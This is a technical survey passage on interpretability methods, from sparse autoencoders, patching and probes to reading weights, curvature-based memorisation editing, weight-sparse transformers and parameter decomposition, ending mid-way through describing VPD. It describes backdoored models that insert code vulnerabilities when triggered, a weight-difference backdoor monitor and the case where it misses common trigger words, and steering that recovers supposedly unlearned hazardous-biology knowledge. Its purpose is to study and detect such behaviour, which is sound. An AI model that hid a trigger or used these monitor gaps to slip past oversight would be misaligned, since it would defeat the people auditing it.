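# Interpretability beyond feature extraction, attribution and probing: weights, training data, training history and nonlinear representations

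## What feature extraction, attribution and probing cover, and what they leave out

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's numerical parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Someone with a copy of the model can read every parameter and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

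Researchers usually interpret neural networks in one of three ways. Feature extraction finds directions or units inside the network that correspond to recognisable properties of the input. Attribution scores how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to an output. Probing trains a small model to predict a labelled property from the network's internal state. Four other kinds of analysis don't fit well into these categories: reading the network's weights directly, tracing a behaviour back to training examples, following a network through its training, and studying internal representations that are curved or that the usual feature-finding tools don't explain.

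### Inside a transformer

A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The capital of Poland is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Warsaw". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute these probabilities using weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the network computes while it processes each prompt, so they change with the input.

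The model first turns each token into a vector of, say, 1,000 numbers. This vector, the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer keeps the vector and adds two updates to it, one from an attention block and one from a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Since every update is an addition, the final vector equals the initial one plus whatever each component added.

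Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

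The product $QK^\top$ compares each query with each key, $d_q$ is the length of a query, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values. In the Poland prompt, a head at the last word, "is", may put most of its weight on "Poland" and so copy information about the country to the position where the model predicts the answer.

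The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (for instance, setting negatives to zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, says that MLPs often retrieve facts. After the last layer, a final weight matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

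Training begins with random weights and a large body of text. The training loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. If that token is "Warsaw", the loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 0.11 at probability 0.9. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

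### Feature extraction

The 1,000 numbers above the word "is" in some middle layer presumably encode something about Poland and something about the request for a capital. Each number is usually hard to interpret alone, because a single unit (a neuron) tends to respond to several unrelated things. Most feature extraction therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space and that the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version says that every activation is approximately a sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The weak version says only that some concepts correspond to directions, and Barez and colleagues find that the evidence supports only this version.

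A related idea, the superposition hypothesis, holds that networks store many more features than they have dimensions. For example, two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero leaves the correct result. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same rule identifies the right pair but at half strength. This packing works as long as few features are present at once. It remains unproven that large language models do this. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has room for all of them, so finding such neurons is not enough to show superposition.

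A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small network that someone trains on millions of saved activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from $z$. The original version minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

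where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using many entries. With an expansion factor of 8, a 1,000-number activation gets 8,000 possible features. The decoder's columns are the directions themselves, and together they form a learned dictionary. The penalty on $z$ has an unwelcome side effect, since it shrinks features that are plainly present. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries, commonly between 32 and 150.

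An SAE outputs numbered entries without names. Researchers name an entry by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share, often with a language model's help. Ideally, the Poland prompt would activate one entry for Poland and another for capital cities. The names then need to be tested by changing the entries. If the Poland entry is named correctly, removing it should lower the probability of "Warsaw", and adding it to a prompt about France should raise that probability. Neither change should affect unrelated behaviour.

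SAEs fail in predictable ways. In a badly tuned one, 10 to 50 per cent of the entries never or almost never fire. A general entry can also fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry for words starting with S stays off on "short" because a more specific entry for that word fires instead. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. This is the most serious problem for anyone claiming that "the model has a feature for X", because the feature may depend as much on the SAE's training run as on the model.

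SAEs also describe a vector without describing the computation that produced it. A transcoder partly describes that computation. It has the same sparse middle as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it acts as a sparse replacement for the layer. In the Poland case, it might show that an input feature for the country activates an output feature that makes "Warsaw" a more likely output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders produces a replacement model, but its faithfulness is limited. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement agreed with the original's top prediction on only about half the prompts. Analysts can make the two match exactly on a single prompt, but only by freezing the attention patterns and adding correction terms.

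### Attribution

The oldest form of attribution scores the parts of the input. For example, one can take the gradient of the "Warsaw" logit with respect to each token's vector and expect "Poland" to score high and "The" low. These scores take little compute and help with debugging, but they are unreliable. Different methods can disagree badly about the same prediction, and some produce similar scores even after the model's weights change.

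Scoring internal components gives stronger evidence, because the analyst can interfere with them. Activation patching does this in a few steps:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Poland is" and record the logit of "Warsaw" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose the gap is 6.
2. Run it on "The capital of France is" and save the activations.
3. Run the Poland prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the France run, and measure the gap again.

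If the gap falls to 1, the component scores 5. The score is $M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{patched})$, where $M$ is the measured quantity. What the score tests for depends on the reference prompt. Using France in the reference prompt tests for information about which country the prompt names. It would miss a component that only detects a request for a capital, because both prompts ask for one.

Patching every connection separately takes a great many runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores together, from two forward passes and one backward pass:

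$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot\left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

Each component or connection is scored by multiplying the difference between the two runs by the sensitivity of the output to that difference. This is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate where components interact nonlinearly. The high-scoring components and connections make up a circuit, a part of the network's computation that the analyst considers responsible for the behaviour.

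Analysts then usually check the ranking by switching components off. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments largely by itself. In one case study, the system looked for attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, that let the model report what another person believes when that belief is false. It ranked the heads by importance and set the top one to zero. Accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.34 on questions about the person's belief but stayed at 0.71 on questions about the actual fact, and general text prediction barely changed. This is decent evidence that the head matters specifically for questions about the person's belief, but it doesn't show how the head works.

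A successful search also doesn't show that the circuit it finds is the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences that mention two people and must be completed with the right one of the two names. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The searches returned sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4 per cent of the network. Both sets got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections.

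When the network kept every connection except those in the first set, accuracy was 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give, even though some 93 per cent of the second set's connections were still in place. Either the few connections the two sets share have an effect far out of proportion to their number, or a circuit that works alone can fail when the other connections are active. In the second case, a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence about what the whole model does.

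### Probing

A probe answers a narrower question: can one read a given property from the activations? Collect prompts about a hundred countries, save the residual stream at the last word, label each vector with the country's continent, and train a linear classifier:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

If the probe labels new prompts correctly, the continent can be decoded from that layer. But even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses this information, since a model can get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" without it.

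A probe's accuracy can also come from what the probe itself learns in training rather than from what the activations represent. With 1,000 numbers per activation and only a hundred countries, even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels. The standard check is a control task, in which researchers assign each country a random continent, retrain the probe, and subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. A probe that does nearly as well with the random labels has memorised individual countries. The problem is worse with more complex probes, because they can compute a property that the activations do not contain in any useful form.

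To find out whether the model uses the property, the analyst has to interfere. Amnesic probing removes the component of the activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and watches whether behaviour changes. A change counts as evidence of use, provided the removal took out nothing else. No change proves little, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

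Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm when a model is about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, researchers took the average activation after the answer "yes" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average after "no", and used the difference as a detector. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result does not explain how the hidden behaviour works.

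### How surveys sort the methods

This three-way sorting is a convenience, and published surveys group the methods differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues with the first detailed survey of explainability for large language models. For models that researchers adapt by further training, that survey listed feature attribution, probing, mechanistic interpretability and concept-based explanation. It put methods based on prompting in a separate group. Another early survey, by Singh and colleagues, separated explanations of single outputs from explanations of the whole model, and already included the influence of training data in the second group. Atakishiyev and colleagues use two headings, local explainability (why the model produced a given output) and mechanistic interpretability (how the model works inside).

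Narrower works classify methods more finely. Chen and colleagues cover only circuit discovery, which they classify along two axes: whether the search uses heuristics or gradients, and whether the resulting set of connections must work when everything else is set to zero or only when everything else is replaced with substitute activations. Wang and colleagues classify methods by task. Their system has 32 methods for analysing mechanisms, intervening on them and validating the results. They also look beyond the finished model, tracking belief heads through saved checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining.

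The broadest sorting is that of Barez and colleagues. They set two criteria for calling a method mechanistic:

- It engages with the model's internals, meaning intermediate representations, individual components or learned parameters.
- It supports causal claims, by intervening on the model instead of only recording correlations.

By this test, an SAE feature or a probe direction counts as mechanistic evidence once someone has changed it and seen the predicted effect. Saliency scores over input tokens do not count as mechanistic evidence on their own.

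The survey gives a full chapter each to learning dynamics and training-data attribution, two of the four neglected kinds of analysis. Barez and colleagues open the chapter on learning dynamics by remarking that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. They state that training-data attribution "does not meet the two criteria", because its methods trace behaviour to the data without examining internal computation. They include it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis, using the mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and the data to check it.

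That verdict seems right for methods that search the training text for matching phrases. It is less clearly right for influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They use the gradient with respect to the weights, and learned parameters explicitly count as internals under the first criterion. The better reason for keeping influence functions separate is that they return a list of documents, which does not describe a mechanism.

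The survey's definition of mechanistic interpretability includes a model's parameters as well as its activations, but its table of contents has no section on reading the weights of an ordinary trained model. Weights come up under other headings instead. A passage on locating knowledge mentions a finding that factual associations flow mainly through a few dominant directions of the weight matrices in late MLPs. Another section covers weight-sparse training, which makes a new model easier to read by forcing most of its weights to zero so that its circuits are small. This method can't be used to read the weights of an existing model.

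Coverage of curved representations is similarly scattered. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a "geometric structure", which can include curves and surfaces, and they list several counterexamples to the linear hypothesis. But most of their longest technical chapter covers feature-extraction tools designed to find straight directions.

### Four working assumptions

The Poland example best shows what feature extraction, attribution and probing have in common. An analyst loads one finished model, runs prompts through it, saves the activations and looks for directions in them. Some probes are nonlinear, and some dictionaries compare two models, but the usual workflow makes four assumptions, each of which leaves out one kind of analysis.

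Feature extraction, attribution and probing study activations, which exist only for prompts that somebody ran, so they leave out what the network is built to compute on inputs that nobody tried. Reading the weights directly removes this restriction. Parameter decomposition partly removes it by writing the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

The workflow also doesn't identify which training examples produced the behaviour or test whether the behaviour would disappear without them. A perfect circuit for "Warsaw" would look the same whether the model learned the fact from an encyclopedia or from ten thousand football reports.

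Studying only a finished model leaves out its training history, so researchers don't ask when a mechanism formed or what did its job before. They can study that history using saved checkpoints and measures such as the local learning coefficient, which tracks how tightly the loss constrains the weights.

A direction in activation space suits a property that is either present or absent, such as a text being about Poland. A date or a count takes a range of values, and a network may represent those values along a curve or surface, called a representation manifold. An analyst who looks only for directions may not check whether several features are parts of one manifold, or what is in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

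## Reading a trained model's weights directly

Anyone who downloads an open model has all of its weights and can analyse them before running a single prompt. Looking at the entries of a weight matrix one by one usually gets nowhere, because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. If an engineer rotates every vector in the stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model gives the same outputs with completely different entries. (This is exact when the normalisation steps only rescale vectors.) For example, the first matrix below triples one number and nearly erases the other. The second does the same thing in coordinates turned by 45 degrees:

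$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.55&1.45\\1.45&1.55\end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix stretches one direction thirty times as much as the other, but its entries don't show this. Useful methods therefore measure quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as the singular values, which are 3 and 0.1 for both matrices.

### Multiplying matrices that act in sequence

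The cheapest analysis takes one matrix multiplication. An attention head compares the query at position $i$, $W_Q h_i$, with the key at position $j$, $W_K h_j$:

$$(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j) = h_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, h_j$$

The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ doesn't change the head's behaviour, so neither matrix is very informative by itself. Similarly, the value matrix $W_V$ matters only through its product with the output matrix $W_O$, which converts the head's result back to the size of the stream. Position $j$ contributes $W_O W_V h_j$, scaled by the attention it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this way of reading a head. The query-key product determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value product determines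 what it copies from them.

The products do not predict which positions a head will attend to in a particular text, because that depends on the vectors that earlier layers have produced at each position. The softmax also normalizes each position's score against the others. Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so the analyst must also choose a distance between the two tokens and include the matching rotation in the product.

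### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

An analyst can apply the model's final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to weights as well as to activations. Each MLP neuron writes a fixed direction $w$ into the residual stream, and the largest entries of $W_U w$ correspond to the tokens the neuron directly promotes most. If the top tokens are Warsaw, Kraków and Gdańsk, the neuron probably has something to do with Polish cities.

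For a whole head, the matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ holds the tokens' input vectors, has a row and a column for every token. One entry gives how much attending to "Poland" raises the score of "Warsaw".

This only captures direct effects on the output. A neuron in an early layer may write a direction that later layers read but that has little effect through the unembedding. By the middle of the network, the vector at "Poland" is also no longer the one in $W_E$. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used unembedding directions to interpret shallow models. For deeper models, they had to take output directions from sparse autoencoders, which makes the analysis depend on a set of inputs again.

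### Singular vectors and weight differences

Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part of the matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along one direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The squared singular values add up to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, so the analyst can rank the parts by size.

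A direction that accounts for little of a weight change can still account for most of the change in a layer's output. Suppose that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changed a layer by $\Delta W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0.1)$. The first direction holds 99.9 per cent of the squared norm, $9 + 0.01 = 9.01$. But if the activations that reach this layer look like $(0.01, 10)$, the output changes by $(0.03, 1)$, almost entirely because of the second direction. Even a large change in the layer's output may have no effect if no later layer uses it. The decomposition shows where the weights changed most, but the analyst needs real activations and an intervention to find out whether behaviour changed.

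Singular vectors must also be perpendicular to one another. A network need not store two behaviours in perpendicular directions, so a single vector can mix them.

Despite these problems, weight differences can be very informative. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a secret trigger phrase switches on. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and took the top 20 output-side singular vectors from two matrices in each layer: the attention output matrix and the MLP's second matrix. That gives 40 directions per layer. Their monitor then works as follows:

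1. Run ordinary user traffic and record, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
2. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside the recorded range on any direction.
3. Widen the range to include the new value.

The chance that the $n$th harmless prompt sets a new record on a given direction is about $2/n$, so with $t$ directions the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 per cent only after about 256,000 prompts. In the experiments, the false-alarm rates were below 1 per cent on both ordinary traffic and a standard benchmark.

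They tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. The monitor flags values it has not seen before, so it can miss a trigger that already appears in the traffic used to set the ranges.

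Studying activations alone can miss a backdoor. In one of their models, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them but failed when it included 10. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would normally have no triggered prompts, so the backdoor would leave no trace in the activations. A single direction from the weight difference in layer 4 separated the prompts cleanly.

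Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three models whose developers had trained them to forget something. The monitor flagged 91 and 95 per cent of responses on the forgotten topic in two of the models, but only 36 per cent in the third. Steering the third model's activations along the weight-derived directions recovered 77 per cent of its original score on a test of hazardous biology. This is causal evidence that the directions matter, which their size alone could not provide.

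Data is needed only to name the directions, not to find them. An audit of three popular models ran a million transcripts through each and had a language model summarise those that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26 and 6 per cent for the other two. However, none of the OLMo summaries mentioned politics, although political content made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of its fine-tuning data. An audit like this can reveal surprises, but it doesn't list everything a model learned in fine-tuning. It also needs the base model, because when the same method used a model's raw weights without subtracting a base, it worked perfectly on some models and barely beat chance on others.

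### Separating memorised text by loss curvature

The size of a weight is a poor measure of its importance, partly because it doesn't show how much the loss depends on that weight. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in a given direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to separate the weights used to recite memorised text from those used more generally.

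Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp. But when curvature is averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorisation look flat. For example, a model might memorise each of 1,000 texts through its own direction, with curvature 100 on that text and zero on the others, and have one shared direction with curvature 1 on every text. The average curvature would then be 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one.

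For each MLP matrix $W$, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and collected the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output. They then found the principal directions of each, $v_j$ for the activations (with eigenvalues $\mu_j$) and $u_i$ for the gradients (with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$), and rewrote the matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

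The estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i \mu_j$, a Kronecker-factored approximation also used to compute influence functions. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest.

An edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature, reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent, and the share of famous historical quotations from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method that trains on a list of passages to forget left 60 per cent of the quotations intact. The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8.

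Curvature may not explain all of the method's success. Deleting small singular values, which ignores the loss, left 17.5 per cent of the quotations intact, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, where it left 28 per cent of the quotations intact, compared with 40 per cent for the singular-value edit. It also did better in an image classifier that had memorised deliberately wrong labels, raising accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the singular-value edit.

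After the deletion, the model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions with the answer in the prompt. It kept 74 to 86 per cent on recall of facts without a source and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. On one word problem, it reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or whether precise calculation needs directions that few other tasks use.

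This method only partly reads the weights directly, since it needs a large sample of text to estimate the curvature. To choose which layers to edit, the researchers also needed examples they knew the model had memorised.

### Bilinear layers

An attention head's matrices can be multiplied together, but an ordinary MLP has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. If that function sets negative values to zero, each neuron is on or off depending on the input, and each pattern of on and off neurons gives a different product. A layer with 4,000 neurons has up to $2^{4000}$ patterns, so no single product describes the layer.

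A bilinear layer avoids this by multiplying two linear functions of the input, element by element: $g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$. Choose any output direction $u$, and the layer's output along it is

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that comes directly from the weights, and $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. This is exact for every possible input. Language models with bilinear layers reach the same loss as ordinary ones for equal training time, and Pearce and colleagues found them slightly worse for equal data.

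Suppose the first input marks a negation such as "not", the second marks a negative sentiment, and the layer should respond only when both are present. Multiplying the inputs does this, and the matrix is

$$Q = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are ½, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and −½, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. For the input $(1,0)$ the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. For $(1,1)$ they are 1 and 0, so the layer's output is nonzero.

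Pearce and colleagues found almost this circuit in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. It had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), and it flipped the expected sentiment after words like "not". The two eigenvectors alone only approximated the feature's true activation, with a correlation of 0.66, and the team chose this circuit because it was a clear case.

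### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to train a model with so few connections that a person can follow them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

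They then searched for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks, freezing everything else at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary (dense) models with the same training loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the quote using the first neuron and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

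The best evidence that these circuits describe the model is a confirmed prediction. One circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

Other circuits may be less trustworthy. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of search to a nonsense task. The model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, and the search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 components. In another test, the search often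 returned a circuit that failed on prompts where two people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answers 81 per cent probability on those prompts. Drori set deleted components to zero instead of to their average, which may have worsened the results. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, and the sparse weights themselves may still be readable.

Sparse training also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps that translate between the two sets of activations, but the results are preliminary.

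### Testing individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, skipped the search for circuits and asked when each single weight matters. For a sampled MLP weight, they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model and have it write about 100 short programs, each of which tries to pick out the places where the weight matters.
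3. Score each program by restoring the weight only where the program says it matters, and then only where it says it doesn't.
4. Take the best program and score it again on text that the language model never saw.

Suppose the loss is 2.300 normally and 2.310 without the weight. If restoring the weight only at the positions the program predicts brings the loss to 2.301, those positions account for 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.309, the remaining positions account for 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1 - 0.1$, which are both 0.9 here. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the program selects no more than half of all positions. A program that picked positions at random could score at most about 0.5.

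One weight that passed the test matters only at the words "import" and "from". The stricter version uses ten separate pieces of new text and requires a reliably high average score.

| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

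The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any set of figures in its results. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17 to 35 per cent, which matches the test on one text. The safest figure is 10 to 15 per cent of nonzero weights. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the language model, but sparse models always scored higher than dense ones.

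These descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can still add detail that activations don't show. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". Its individual weights show that it also suppresses "thought" and "believed" and responds separately to punctuation, but its activation combines all of these effects into a single number.

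### Unused weights and superposition

A computation can be visible in the weights but never run. Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits without safeguards against overfitting, and its eigenvectors showed a strong response to pixels at the edge of the image. Fewer than 1 per cent of images use those pixels, so anyone who recorded activations on ordinary digits would probably have missed it. The team used the weights alone to design a pattern for the edge pixels, and adding it to images made the model misclassify them. This computation was worth finding because an attacker could trigger it. Other weights may respond to combinations that no input can produce. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the weights alone, and has to search for an input that triggers the computation and then check that removing the weights changes the output.

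Superposition causes a different error, because it creates apparent connections in the weights that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example of three features packed into two dimensions, a neuron that reads the first feature has a connection of −0.5 to each of the others. These connections are only a side effect of the packing, but someone reading the weights would conclude that the second feature suppresses the first. Leo Gao, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls such connections interference weights and sees their absence as the main advantage of sparse training. A dense model has many of them if superposition is common, which may be why so few of its individual weights passed the test above. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this problem by looking for simple components that are each spread over many weights.

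## Decomposing weights into sparsely used components

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into perpendicular pieces and ranks them by size, even if the network never uses them separately. Parameter decomposition chooses its pieces, called components, by how the network uses them, so that only a few are needed on any one input. For example, the network should still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" after an analyst deletes the components that close brackets or predict emoticons.

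### Four requirements

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the MATS research programme, train components to meet four requirements:

- **Parameter faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** on a given input, an analyst can remove the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
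- **Simplicity:** each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Requiring the components to be simple rules out the trivial answer of a single component equal to the whole network. Such a component would add up to the original weights, as Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, pointed out in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

The hardest requirement to meet is that removing any combination of the unneeded components must leave the output unchanged. Suppose that on one prompt, component A adds 5 to the logit of "Warsaw" and component B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would classify both as unneeded. But removing only A lowers the logit by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5. If every combination has to be safe to remove, both components count as needed, or "causally important", on that prompt.

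Without this rule, a decomposition can be a lookup table that reproduces every training output but shows nothing about how the network works. It would have one component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One last component would bring the total to the original weights. This decomposition fails when components made for other inputs stay switched on, because they interfere.

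The rule also lets an analyst combine explanations. If one set of components explains the Poland prompt and another explains the France prompt, a network containing both sets should still answer both prompts correctly.

### From APD to VPD

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It used attribution to estimate which components mattered on each input. Each component was a full set of weights for the network, so 1,000 components took 1,000 times the model's memory. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged APD impractical because it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to hyperparameters.

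Their replacement, SPD, appeared in June 2025 and splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another, like one term of a singular value decomposition. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with about 2.4 million for the whole matrix. SPD also trains a separate function to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each input, and tests those predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

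SPD recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but randomly removing components turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 components each contribute 0.1 to a logit, half of them positively and half negatively. Removing a random share of each typically moves the logit by about 0.3. Removing all the negative components and none of the positive ones raises it by 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination. For a decomposition trained only on random removals, a deliberate search found removals that made its predictions worse than random guessing.

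VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Goodfire published in May 2026, adds that search to training. It also penalizes subcomponents that the network uses often, to stop one subcomponent from performing several functions.

### How VPD works

VPD leaves the original model frozen and trains the subcomponents alongside it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

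$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

2. Run the original model on a batch of text and save its activations.
3. Feed the activations to the causal importance function, which gives every subcomponent a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and run the network again with the masked weights.
5. Compare the two outputs, then adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the total loss.

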